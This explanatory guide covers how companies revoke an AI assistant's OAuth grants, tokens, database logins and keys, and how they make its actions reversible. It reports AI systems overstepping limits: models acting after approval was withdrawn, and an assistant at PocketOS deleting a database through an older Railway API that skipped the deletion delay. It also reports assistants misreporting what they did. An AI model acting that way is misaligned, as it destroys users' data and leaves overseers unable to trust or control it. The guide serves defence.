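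This approach works only for predictable tasks, and a developer has to write a tool for each one. For an unusual refund, such as one for a damaged door, Joan can use the payment service herself. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) warns that a permitted call can return a credential with more power than the task requires, so the developer should also control what each tool returns.

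## Revoking access and checking that it has ended

Joan's company has carefully limited her assistant, but the assistant's access should still end when nobody needs it, when Joan leaves, or when someone may have stolen a credential. Disconnecting the assistant in its own settings may not be enough, because its maker may delete the stored token but leave the consent grant in place at the mail provider. Any other copy of the token would then still work.

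OAuth has a standard way for the maker to end the connection. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how the assistant's software sends the token to the provider's authorization server, which invalidates it immediately, though some of the provider's other servers may register the change slightly later. If the software sends a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports this. The server replies with the code 200, meaning success, even if the token was invalid to begin with, so a connector that sent a garbled token would also appear to have succeeded.

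It is safer for Joan or an administrator to remove the grant at the mail provider, using the list of connected applications that the company used for its inventory. They can then see that the grant is gone.

### How long an access token outlasts the grant

Some access tokens are only reference numbers, which the mail service looks up with the authorization server each time a program uses one. Revoking such a token takes effect at the next request. Self-contained tokens carry their permissions and expiry time under the issuer's digital signature, and the service accepts them without contacting the issuer. The issuer cannot undo that signature once the token is in circulation (API Evangelist, 2026). Unless the service gets newer information, it will accept the token until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account.

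Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. A forum answer, Microsoft Q&A's *How to revoke token*, tells administrators that they cannot revoke these tokens, only the refresh tokens behind them. That is still a sensible assumption for many services, but Microsoft has an exception called continuous access evaluation, which became generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system, notifies participating services of certain events, and they then reject tokens that have not yet expired. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists the events:

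- an administrator disables or deletes the user's account
- someone changes or resets the user's password
- someone turns on a second login check for the user
- an administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens
- Microsoft's software detects a high risk that someone has compromised the account

Services usually react almost at once, but the delay can reach 15 minutes. The first services with the feature were Teams, SharePoint and Exchange, which handles mail. Others have joined since. Wong (2025) announced the feature for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, where disabled users could previously keep access for up to an hour.

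The program using the token has to support the feature too. If Joan's assistant doesn't, the company should assume that its last access token will work for the full hour.

If the assistant does support continuous evaluation, removing only its consent grant may end access more slowly than expected. Programs that support continuous evaluation receive tokens that last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on the listed events to cut them off. Those events all concern the user as a whole, and removing one application's grant is not among them. An administrator who only removes the grant could therefore leave a token working into the next day. Revoking all of Joan's sessions as well should prevent this, though she would have to sign in again everywhere.

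Microsoft issues a new refresh token each time one is used but does not revoke the old one, which the program is expected to delete. If the assistant's maker kept an old token in a backup, a thief could use that copy until its own 90-day lifetime ended. Revoking all of the user's refresh tokens prevents this.

### Whether a password change ends the connection

People who suspect a break-in often change the password first. Whether that disconnects an assistant depends on the provider, the permissions and how the assistant signs in, so advice on this conflicts.

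Whether a password change ends an app's access to a Google account depends mainly on the app's permissions. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that the change revokes both access and refresh tokens for applications that use mail scopes, and Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) likewise reports that it invalidates refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes. A connector that reads only calendars or Drive files will therefore probably keep working after a password change.

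Even for mail, programs built on Apps Script, Google's tool for automating office work, keep their access. So do programs that use an app password, a separate password that Google creates for one program. A program that already has a mail session open through the older IMAP protocol can continue until its access token expires, usually within an hour.

At Microsoft, the effect of a password change on an assistant's refresh token depends on where the assistant runs and who makes the change. An assistant on its maker's servers normally has its own secret, so Microsoft classes it differently from a program on Joan's laptop. The table shows what happens to the token in each case.

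| Event | Assistant on its maker's servers | Program on Joan's laptop, signed in with her password | Program on Joan's laptop, signed in without a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working |
| Joan changes or resets it herself | Keeps working | Revoked | Keeps working |
| An administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Keeps working | Revoked | Keeps working |
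| An administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |
| An administrator revokes all her refresh tokens | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |

So if Joan changes her own password, a typical AI assistant stays connected to her Microsoft mailbox. Password changes are on the list of events for continuous evaluation, which concerns access tokens, so the mail service may reject the assistant's current access token. But the assistant's refresh token survives, and the assistant can use it to get another access token.

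A company should change a password that a thief may know, and remove the assistant's grant as a separate step.

### Procedures for each kind of access

| What to end | What to do | What can continue afterwards | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant | Remove it at the mail provider | Access tokens that have not expired | The grant is gone from the provider's list |
| Refresh tokens | Revoke the user's sessions at the provider | Sessions that other companies issued | The assistant has to request a new sign-in |
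| Access tokens | Wait for the longest possible lifetime, or use a service that can reject them early | Requests the service has already accepted | The provider's log shows no later access |
| API key | Revoke it at the service that issued it | Other keys, including any made with this one | The service refuses a harmless test request |
| Database login | Block new logins, then close open sessions | Other logins the assistant can reach | The server lists no sessions under that name |
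| Scheduled jobs | Delete them in every system that runs them | Jobs that use another credential | Nothing happens at the next scheduled time |
| The vendor's copies | Ask the vendor to delete them | Backups, for a time | The vendor confirms in writing |

An administrator can check that mailbox access has ended by asking the assistant for a message that arrived after the revocation. Asking for an older message is not a reliable test, because the assistant may have its text in a previous conversation. According to Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), a program that uses a revoked token receives an HTTP 400 or 401 error. The assistant's report that it has disconnected is not enough, because assistants often misreport what they have done.

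Closing a database login takes two commands. In PostgreSQL, the administrator first blocks new logins on the production server:

```sql
ALTER ROLE joan_assistant NOLOGIN;
```

But a connector often keeps a session open for hours or days, and neither this command nor the password's expiry date closes it. Once the change has reached the read replica, the administrator closes the open sessions there:

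```sql
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'joan_assistant';
```

If the administrator runs the second command too early, the connector can log in again. Running that command again a minute later should return no rows.

An API key is harder to revoke when other programs use it. The company can replace it without an outage as follows:

1. Create a new key with the same permissions or fewer.
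2. Put it into each program that still needs it, and test each program.
3. Revoke the old key at the payment service. If the service offers a grace period, choose immediate revocation.
4. Send a harmless look-up with the old key and check that the service refuses it.

If the key may have been stolen, the company should revoke it first and accept the outage. Deleting the key from the assistant's settings removes only one copy, as the OpenCode breach showed.

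Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook because they may run in the assistant, in an automation tool or on a company server. Revoking a credential usually makes a job fail without deleting it, so the job may start again if someone reconnects the account months later.

The vendor may also hold messages, files, conversation histories and the notes its assistant keeps as memory. Revoking access stops the vendor from collecting more data but does not delete what it already has. Before the vendor deletes anything, the company should export any records it has to keep. Afterwards, it should ask which data the vendor deleted and when the last backup will expire, since it can't inspect the vendor's servers.

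### What still works after an employee leaves

Suppose Joan leaves a company that uses Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Users revoke access* tells administrators to disable the user's account, revoke the refresh tokens and disable the user's devices. For the first two steps, the administrator clears "Account enabled", saves the change and selects "Revoke sessions", according to the June 2026 version of the instructions recorded in Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026).

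Joan's administrator completes all three steps at 10:00 but forgets the database login and the payment key, which a connector on a company server uses. The assistant last renewed its mail token at 9:55. It prepares a list of late orders at 8:00 each morning.

| | 10:05 | 11:00 | 10:00 on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan signing in to her work account | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The assistant reading her mail, without continuous evaluation | Works until 10:55 | Ended | Ended |
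| The assistant reading her mail, with continuous evaluation | May work until about 10:15 | Ended | Ended |
| The assistant's database login | Works | Works | Works |
| The payment look-up key | Works | Works | Works |
| The morning list of late orders | Scheduled | Scheduled | Ran at 8:00 |
| Joan's open session on the assistant's website | Probably works | Depends on the maker | Depends on the maker |

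Joan's access would appear to have ended at 11:00 to someone who checked only her Microsoft account, but on Thursday morning she could still open the assistant on her phone and read the new list of late orders. Microsoft can't end a session that the assistant's maker issued. The maker's website may send her back to Microsoft to sign in again, but some applications never do this while their own session is valid.

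Companies can automate part of this. Microsoft's provisioning service removes departing users from connected applications and typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, so it could close Joan's account with the assistant's maker by about 10:40. This works only if the assistant supports the service, and it wouldn't cover a personal account. Any files on her laptop remain readable while it is offline, because a remote wipe needs an internet connection.

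If the company uses Google and only changes her password, her Gmail connector should fail almost immediately. A separate connector for Drive files could still be working on Thursday, since the password change probably doesn't affect it.

For a planned departure, the administrator should start by blocking Joan's assistant at the connector, which cuts it off from the database and the payment service in one step. The administrator can then close the login and revoke the key. Next, the administrator should disable her account, and then her account with the assistant's maker. A list of her connections, written when she set them up, would let the administrator do all this in minutes.

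*Global Token Revocation*, a draft standard (Parecki, 2026), would automate more of the revocation. A company's sign-in system could send each outside service one request to revoke all of a user's tokens. Services would have to adopt the standard, and it would not revoke the payment key, because that key belongs to the company's account rather than to Joan.

### Work that outlives its authorization

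Even after every token has expired, something the assistant started earlier may still happen. Zhu and Wang (2026) examine this problem in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. Suppose that before 10:00 on Wednesday, Joan's assistant had done the following:

- It gave a mailing service 40 price notices to send at noon. The notices are now queued messages, and the mailing service will send them with its own credentials.
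- It created a new credential so that a second assistant could read the order files. Revoking the original token may not affect this derived credential.
- It arranged a $500 refund that needs only a final confirmation. If the payment service doesn't check the authorization again at that stage, this prepared operation can still go through.

An administrator might stop the assistant, see its program exit and revoke its token, yet actions the assistant had already started could still proceed. A cancellation request is also weak assurance that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang note that the Model Context Protocol lets a cancelled task take time to stop, and that A2A, a protocol for communication between assistants, guarantees only an attempt to cancel.

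Shutting down everything the assistant ever started could disrupt other people's work. A colleague of Joan's, for example, may also rely on the morning list of late orders and have separate permission for it. Zhu and Wang would let that job continue only if the system explicitly moves it to the colleague's authorization, because otherwise it would still be running on Joan's.

Their procedure works roughly like this:

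1. The company's system records that Joan's authorization has ended and issues nothing further under it.
2. Each service that could still act sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any new action relying on the old authorization.
3. Each service lists the work it had already accepted and states what happened to it.
4. The system matches every message that one service sent with a receipt from another.
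5. It combines these records into a verdict.

The fourth step matters because two services can both truthfully report having no work left while a message is on its way between them.

A check on whether access has ended returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the old authorization has ended and can't cause any new action. "Not quiescent" means that the system has found something still active. "Indeterminate" means that the system can't determine which is true, for instance because a service doesn't expose its queue. If a service doesn't respond, the verdict stays "indeterminate", however long the company waits. "Quiescent" doesn't mean that anyone has reversed earlier actions, which is a separate task.

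Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 simulated cases, all of which ended as they had specified. The simulated service still carried out an action that the assistant had scheduled earlier in the two cases with only a cancellation and in the one case that ended the authorization without a fence. In the two cases with a fence, it rejected the same action both before and after a restart.

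These tests involved no outside service, real credential or payment. The 17 cases show that the software follows its design, but they don't measure how often real assistants leave work behind. The argument that the problem exists doesn't depend on them, since a service that never rechecks a token can't detect that someone has revoked it. The harder part is using the method in practice, which requires a complete list of the services the work could reach and support for fences in each one.

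A company can still apply the three verdicts by hand. At 11:00 on Wednesday, the administrator could mark Joan's mailbox token "ended", the database login "not ended" and the mailing service "cannot tell". The administrator would then phone about the mailing service before noon.

### When someone withdraws an approval mid-task

The same gap can occur within a single task. Joan might approve a refund and then withdraw her approval while the assistant is still preparing the request. If the payment service checks only that the invoice hasn't changed, it will issue the refund.

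*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) begins its study of such cases with 17 security advisories about flaws that the makers of three AI products had fixed. In 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but it did not cover what the assistant did. For example, a user approved a command without seeing its hidden arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something changed. One user approved a script that someone then rewrote, and the assistant ran the new version. The counts don't show how common these flaws are, because the study selected only cases that met its criteria and 13 of the advisories concern OpenClaw.

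Santos-Grueiro then tested whether models would notice if an approval was withdrawn or something else relevant changed partway through a task. Five models worked on 18 simulated office tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Depending on the run, the model received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the model completed the task without valid authorization.

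| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

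Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's system refused some of the requests as possible cybersecurity misuse.

The results without a signal are partly unfair to the models, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, their ordinary tools could have shown it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. A notice worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped much less, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the others often didn't use it. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the final request before the notice could arrive.

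A notice also can't help if the model has no turn left to react. LangChain, a common toolkit for building assistants, can pause for a person's approval and then carry out the action without checking again that it is still authorized. In a separate test with five ticket-handling tasks, the standard setup applied all 28 changes that were no longer authorized, and adding a check blocked all of them.

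Santos-Grueiro therefore argues that the service should check, in the same indivisible step as the change, that the approval is still valid and covers this exact action. If the service checks even a second earlier, someone could withdraw the approval before it makes the change.

In another experiment, assistants fixed software bugs and published the result. After the project's owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 attempted 12 publications on a service that didn't check permission, and all 12 went through. They looked like successes because the code passed its tests every time. When the service checked permission, no publications went through after it was withdrawn, while 12 with valid permission did. After a refusal, the assistants usually published to a staging area, for which they had separate approval, as their instructions told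 them to.

The 12-to-0 result is not very surprising, because a service that checks permissions correctly will always refuse a revoked one. The more useful finding is that capable models went ahead when nothing stopped them, and that most found a permitted alternative after a refusal.

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the authorization step on average, and less than 1 millisecond to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. But the comparison was with a simpler program that performed the same kind of check, so a service with no check would probably see a larger delay. Joan wouldn't notice either delay on a refund. The larger burden is that each service has to build the check into its own system.

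### Expiry dates and reviews

Automatic expiry ends access even if no one remembers to revoke it, but many expiry rules depend on inactivity. Unified.to reports that Google's refresh tokens can stop working after six months without use. An assistant in regular use never reaches that limit or Microsoft's 90-day one. To end its access, the company needs to set a date for someone, or a scheduled script, to remove the grant.

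A short lifetime limits how long a forgotten connection stays open, but Joan spends more time reconnecting. The table is based on the assumptions that each reconnection takes her two minutes and that people forget connections at random times.

| Fixed lifetime | Reconnections per year | Joan's time per year | Average time a forgotten connection stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 250, one per working day | More than 8 hours | Half a day |
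| 7 days | 52 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 8 minutes | 45 days |
| 1 year | 1 | 2 minutes | 6 months |

These figures leave out the work that fails before anyone reconnects. Google lets companies limit sessions for its cloud services to between 1 and 24 hours, and warns developers not to run long jobs on a server with an employee's credentials. When the session ends, the job fails because nobody is there to sign in. While an application is still marked as being in testing, Google also issues it refresh tokens that expire after seven days. A company that builds its own assistant and never changes that setting can be surprised when the assistant loses access. An application often can't tell from Google's error whether a token expired or someone revoked it, so Unified.to recommends asking the user to reconnect. Employees who see that request every week may approve it without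 thinking, even after an administrator has removed the connection on purpose.

Very short lifetimes can also fail for technical reasons. Santos-Grueiro tested single-use approvals that expired after a set time. With 16 workers running in one program on a desktop computer, the typical delay was 342 milliseconds, so almost none of the approvals that lasted 100 milliseconds were still valid when the service received them. With a one-second limit, nearly 99% of the actions succeeded when each worker changed a different record. But such an approval can stay valid until it expires even if access is withdrawn, so a longer limit leaves more time for an unwanted action.

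Microsoft also found that shortening access token lifetimes made its products less reliable without eliminating the risk, so it developed continuous evaluation. For most connections, a company should probably leave access token lifetimes at an hour and put the fixed end date on the grant, the key or the database login.

A 90-day limit on access to the mailbox and the database is a reasonable starting point, with a reminder a week before it expires so that the assistant doesn't stop working in the middle of the workday. A company that can't manage quarterly renewals might allow a year for a read-only calendar connection, but not for a mailbox.

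The reviewer checks whether the work still exists, whether the permissions still match it and who now owns the connection. Reviewing broad grants every quarter would leave a forgotten one open for about six weeks on average. With more than six months between reviews, the reviewer also could no longer see when the assistant last used an older grant on many Google Workspace plans, because they keep the log of application activity for only six months.

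The company should check a connection as soon as its owner changes jobs or leaves, its vendor reports a break-in, or the assistant requests new permissions, without waiting for the next review. If nobody can say what a connection is for, the administrator can disable it for two weeks before deleting it. Someone who depends on it will usually complain within a few days, though a quarterly job may not fail until after the connection has been deleted.

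## Making an assistant's actions reversible

Revoking an assistant's access prevents new mistakes but doesn't reverse old ones. Suppose Joan had kept the broad permissions she first approved, and her assistant deleted 200 customer emails, refunded $500 to the wrong restaurant, and sent Harbor Grill another customer's invoice. Her company could recover all the emails and ask the restaurant to return the money, but Harbor Grill would still know what a competitor paid for an oven.

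### What someone can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone has saved the complete earlier state.
- Whoever is restoring it can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

Emails in the trash meet all three conditions. A wrong delivery date may not meet them, even if the connector saved the correct date, because the restaurant may have already booked an electrician for the wrong one.

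When an action can't be undone exactly, a second action can sometimes offset it. If the assistant charges a card by mistake, the company can refund the charge. A mistaken refund is harder to offset because the customer has to agree to pay again. Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class, "hard to recover", for actions whose recovery depends on another person.

A disclosure can't be reversed. If the assistant reveals an API key, the company can replace the key so that the exposed one stops working, but that doesn't undo anything a thief has already done with it.

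Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings, with AI help, for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. In this draft, they rated 115 of the 203 tools that change something (57%) as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the 536 tools, also with AI suggestions, and 75 of the new ratings matched the draft while 67 were more severe. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

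An action can also be reversible in one setting but not in another. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A company should therefore test recovery on its own systems.

### How long recovery remains possible

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Move a Gmail message to the trash | Yes | 30 days for the user, then 25 more for a Workspace administrator |
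| Permanently delete a Gmail message | Possibly, by an administrator | 25 days |
| Discard a Gmail draft | No | None |
| Delete an Outlook message with Shift+Delete | Yes | 14 days by default, 30 at most |
| Permanently delete an Outlook message through Microsoft Graph | Yes, by an administrator | The same 14 to 30 days |
| Send an email | No, after a brief delay in Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds |
| Change a database record | Yes, before the change is final. Afterwards, only if someone saved the old value | Depends on the connector and the backups |
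| Delete a storage volume at Railway | Yes | 48 hours |
| Charge a card by mistake | A refund can offset it | Depends on the payment service |
| Refund the wrong customer | Only if the customer pays again | No fixed limit |
| Reveal a key or a customer's data | No | None |

Users can recover deleted Gmail messages for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Administrators can restore them for another 25 days but can't restore deleted drafts, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. So if Joan's assistant discards a draft she has spent an hour correcting, she will have to rewrite it.

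A program can permanently delete a Gmail message without moving it to the trash. Google's *Method*, the reference page for the command that does this, warns that the deletion can't be undone and recommends using the trash instead. An administrator may still be able to recover the message, since the administrator guide covers mail permanently deleted within the past 25 days, but the company should test this with an unimportant message. The company can also block the command by not granting the full-mailbox scope it requires.

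Microsoft's equivalent command needs only Mail.ReadWrite, the permission that lets Joan's assistant write drafts in Outlook without sending them. It moves a message to a folder that Microsoft says Outlook can't open. The command doesn't ask for confirmation or report whether it worked, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (2025). An administrator can still recover the message until the retention period ends (Microsoft, *Change how long permanently deleted items are kept for an Exchange Online mailbox*).

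Exchange Online keeps email recoverable for 14 days by default after it is removed from the Deleted Items folder, and a company can extend this to 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*. If an employee takes a three-week vacation, the default period could run out before they notice that anything is missing. A company that grants an assistant the Mail.ReadWrite permission should extend the period to 30 days.

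Gmail's Undo Send setting lets users delay outgoing mail by 5 to 30 seconds, according to NinjaOne, which sells IT management software. The setting is part of Gmail's own interface, so a connector that sends mail through the API probably bypasses it.

### Delayed deletion at Railway

Soft delete means marking data as deleted while keeping it recoverable for a set time. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS incident, uses it for storage volumes. As Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes it, a deletion from the dashboard works like this:

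1. Railway's server checks that the user is an administrator. If the user has set up a second login check, the server requires that too.
2. The server starts a background job and records who requested the deletion.
3. The job marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away. The data stays on the disk.
4. The job emails the project's administrators.
5. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to pass. The workflow software keeps a history of each job, so the job can resume if a server restarts.
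6. If someone cancels, the job removes the deletion time and restores the volume.
7. Otherwise, a second job disconnects the volume from the customer's programs, erases the data and updates Railway's records.

The assistant at PocketOS bypassed all of these safeguards by sending its request to an older part of Railway's API. Railway had added the delay to the dashboard, which people use, but not to the API, where an assistant is more likely to send its commands. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts relied on the API to carry out each command immediately. The old API route also made the volume's backups look unavailable.

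Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to backups. With that delay, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion on Saturday morning, when its customers noticed the missing bookings. Crane did not announce the recovery until Monday, April 27, three days after the deletion, in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

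A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an assistant deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, Railway permanently erases it at 5 p.m. on Sunday. An office that closes for the weekend may not read the warning email until Monday, and it may be months before anyone notices that a rarely used archive is gone.

The simplified code in Abdelwahab's article has another weakness. It deletes the volume immediately if the request lacks the delay setting, the user's identity or an identifier for the change. A service should refuse an incomplete deletion request rather than skip the delay. Railway's current code may differ from the article's version.

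### Staged changes and delayed sending

Railway's dashboard also stages changes, collecting them in a list and applying none until the user deploys them. If an assistant proposes adding a service, changing a setting and removing a database, the user can discard the removal and deploy the rest. This protection fails if the user approves the list without reading it, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands. It also fails if the assistant can make the same changes through an API that skips the list.

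Drafts do the same for email. A connector can also hold each approved message for, say, ten minutes before sending it. That would give Joan time to stop a message if she notices a wrong recipient just after approving it, but it wouldn't help with a mistake she learns about only when the customer replies.

### Database transactions

A transaction groups database changes so that they all take effect or none do. If Joan's assistant may correct delivery dates, its connector can use one to check each correction before making it final:

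```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET delivery_date = '2026-12-18'
WHERE order_id = 8841;
-- The connector checks that exactly one row changed.
COMMIT;
```

If the update changed 300 rows instead of one, the connector sends `ROLLBACK` in place of `COMMIT`, and the database discards the changes. The connector should check the row count itself rather than wait for Joan, because her colleagues can't change the same order until the transaction ends.

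After `COMMIT`, a rollback no longer works. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed each change before returning its result, so a later `ROLLBACK` had nothing to reverse. To undo a committed change, the connector needs the old value. If the date was originally December 11, it can send:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET delivery_date = '2026-12-11'
WHERE order_id = 8841
  AND delivery_date = '2026-12-18';
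```

The last condition keeps the command from overwriting later work. If a colleague has since moved the delivery to December 20, the command changes nothing, and a person can decide which date is right. Waghmare and Sufi tested this method and got the same result.

### Backups the assistant can't delete

A backup protects against an assistant only if the assistant's credentials can't delete it. The company should keep backups under a separate account and store that account's credentials where the assistant can't read them. The read replica that Joan's assistant queries is not a backup, because it copies a mistaken deletion from the production server within seconds.

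Restoring a backup can also destroy good data. Suppose the company makes a backup at midnight and an assistant damages 40 orders at 4 p.m. Restoring the whole database would repair those orders but erase everything the sales team entered that day.

In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight cases where someone had edited the file after the assistant. A program that merged the versions removed the assistant's change and kept the later edit in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve. For a database, the company can restore the backup to a separate server and copy back only the damaged orders.

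### GoEX and compensating actions

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed software that would give assistants a general undo function. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to approve it in advance. Reviewing actions afterwards works only if someone can reverse a bad result or has limited the damage beforehand.

For an API request, GoEX looks up the opposite action in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model proposes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time. Such a mistake could be harmful. For example, undoing a Slack message means deleting it, and a badly written command might delete several messages. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and allow only actions they know how to reverse.

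When an assistant changes a database, GoEX can either have the model write a command that undoes the change or keep the transaction open until the user decides. Keeping the transaction open is reliable but slows the database. An undo command lets others keep working but may be wrong, so GoEX first tests it on a small artificial database. GoEX can't unsend email, so the researchers suggest limiting the assistant to reading it.

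Several later systems use an approach from 1987 called a saga. A saga pairs each step of a long job, such as booking a room, with a compensating action, such as cancelling the booking, and runs the compensating actions in reverse order if the job fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes two examples. SagaLLM, from 2025, has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the job, and STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions that a separate agent can reverse.

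A saga can undo a step only if that step has a compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that assumes a tool has no side effects if the system can't find a compensating action for it. That assumption is dangerous for email, where the compensating action may be missing because a sent message can't be undone.

Restoring an assistant's own memory and files doesn't undo its actions in outside services. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the AgentRewind system can return an assistant to an earlier point but treats the assistant's calls to outside services as irreversible.

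### Holding irreversible actions until the end

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensating actions with delay. In the paper's example, an assistant books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, though the hotel may charge a fee. It holds the email until every other step has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

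The researchers tested Atomix on simulated retail tasks using GPT-4.1, an old model, and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicate or unfinished actions behind. Six alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. A seventh, which restarts from saved checkpoints, completed 16 tasks, so this test doesn't show that Atomix is better than checkpoints.

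The difference was clearer with email. The researchers set up 500 cases in which a task failed or was cancelled and its email should not have gone out. The table shows how many emails each method sent anyway.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labeled | 300 |
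| Atomix, with email correctly labeled | 0 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods matched its score, but developers had to write more code for each tool. Atomix relies heavily on someone labeling each tool correctly, as the 300 mistaken emails show. It can't control an assistant that finds a key in a file and calls the service directly. If a task has to send two emails, the first can go out before the second fails.

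*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the delay to the whole task. It makes file changes in a temporary copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks where the information in each message came from. If an assistant reads a log containing an API key, summarizes it and tries to post the summary on Slack, Cordon can stop the post even if the key no longer appears verbatim.

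In 45 risky test tasks, an unprotected assistant carried out the harmful action every time. Methods based on existing defenses stopped 14 in advance, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score probably overstates how well it would do in an office. In separate tests, undoing local changes typically took about 4 milliseconds. Cordon can't undo a message once it has left the outbox.

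### When a retry repeats the action

Suppose the payment service refunds $500 to Harbor Grill, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The assistant sees an error and tries again, and the restaurant receives $1,000.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how assistants handle a lost confirmation by running each of 12 simulated office tasks twice, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of the normal runs. When they simply retried after a lost confirmation, they recovered in only 21% of the cases they had completed normally, and 58% of all trials with this method produced a duplicate action.

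An idempotency key can prevent duplicates. The assistant's software attaches the same unique identifier to both requests, so the service recognizes the second as a repeat. Recovery rose to 33% when only some services supported these keys, and to 97%, with no duplicates, when the researchers added support to all 12 tasks. Before Joan's company automates refunds, it should confirm that the payment service supports idempotency keys, because a key does nothing if the service ignores it.

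Without that support, the connector should check whether the refund already exists before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends this for any tool whose response may not match what happened. In UndoBench, checking first raised recovery from 43% to 75% on the four tasks used to test it. Checking helped much less when a task had stopped halfway, because the assistant didn't always have a way to repair what was missing.

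### Recovering from a mistake

When an assistant has done damage, the company can work in this order:

1. **Stop the assistant**, including its scheduled jobs and queued messages. Don't ask it to repair the damage. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse.
2. **Cut its access** at each service that issued it a credential.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Export the records from the mail provider, the database and the payment service, along with the assistant's conversation history. If the company uses Google Vault, which retains mail for legal and similar purposes, put a hold on the mailbox so that Google doesn't purge deleted messages.
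4. **Check the actual state** in each service. An assistant in *Agents of Chaos* reported deleting an email that was still there, and Replit's agent said that recoverable data was gone.
5. **Restore what is recoverable**, starting with whatever has the shortest recovery window. Keep a copy of the damaged data in case the restoration goes wrong.
6. **Notify the people affected**, and ask a lawyer whether the company also has to tell a regulator.

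After Joan's bad Friday, an administrator would first stop the assistant and revoke its mailbox grant, database login and payment key. The mail log would show which 200 messages the assistant had deleted, and Joan could move them out of the trash. If she discovered the loss more than 30 days later, the administrator would have to restore them. Google warns that nobody can pause or stop a restoration once it starts and that the messages may take several days to appear, so the administrator should choose the date range carefully.

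Joan would then ask the restaurant to return the $500. She would ask Harbor Grill to delete the invoice and tell the other customer what had happened. Harbor Grill might agree, but she couldn't verify that it had deleted every copy.

Revoking access does not retrieve data that someone has already copied. A thief who has downloaded Joan's mailbox can read the copy without a token. The company can make the copy less useful by replacing every password and key in it. It can also warn customers whose bank details appear there to expect fake invoices, but it can do little about the contracts and salary discussions.
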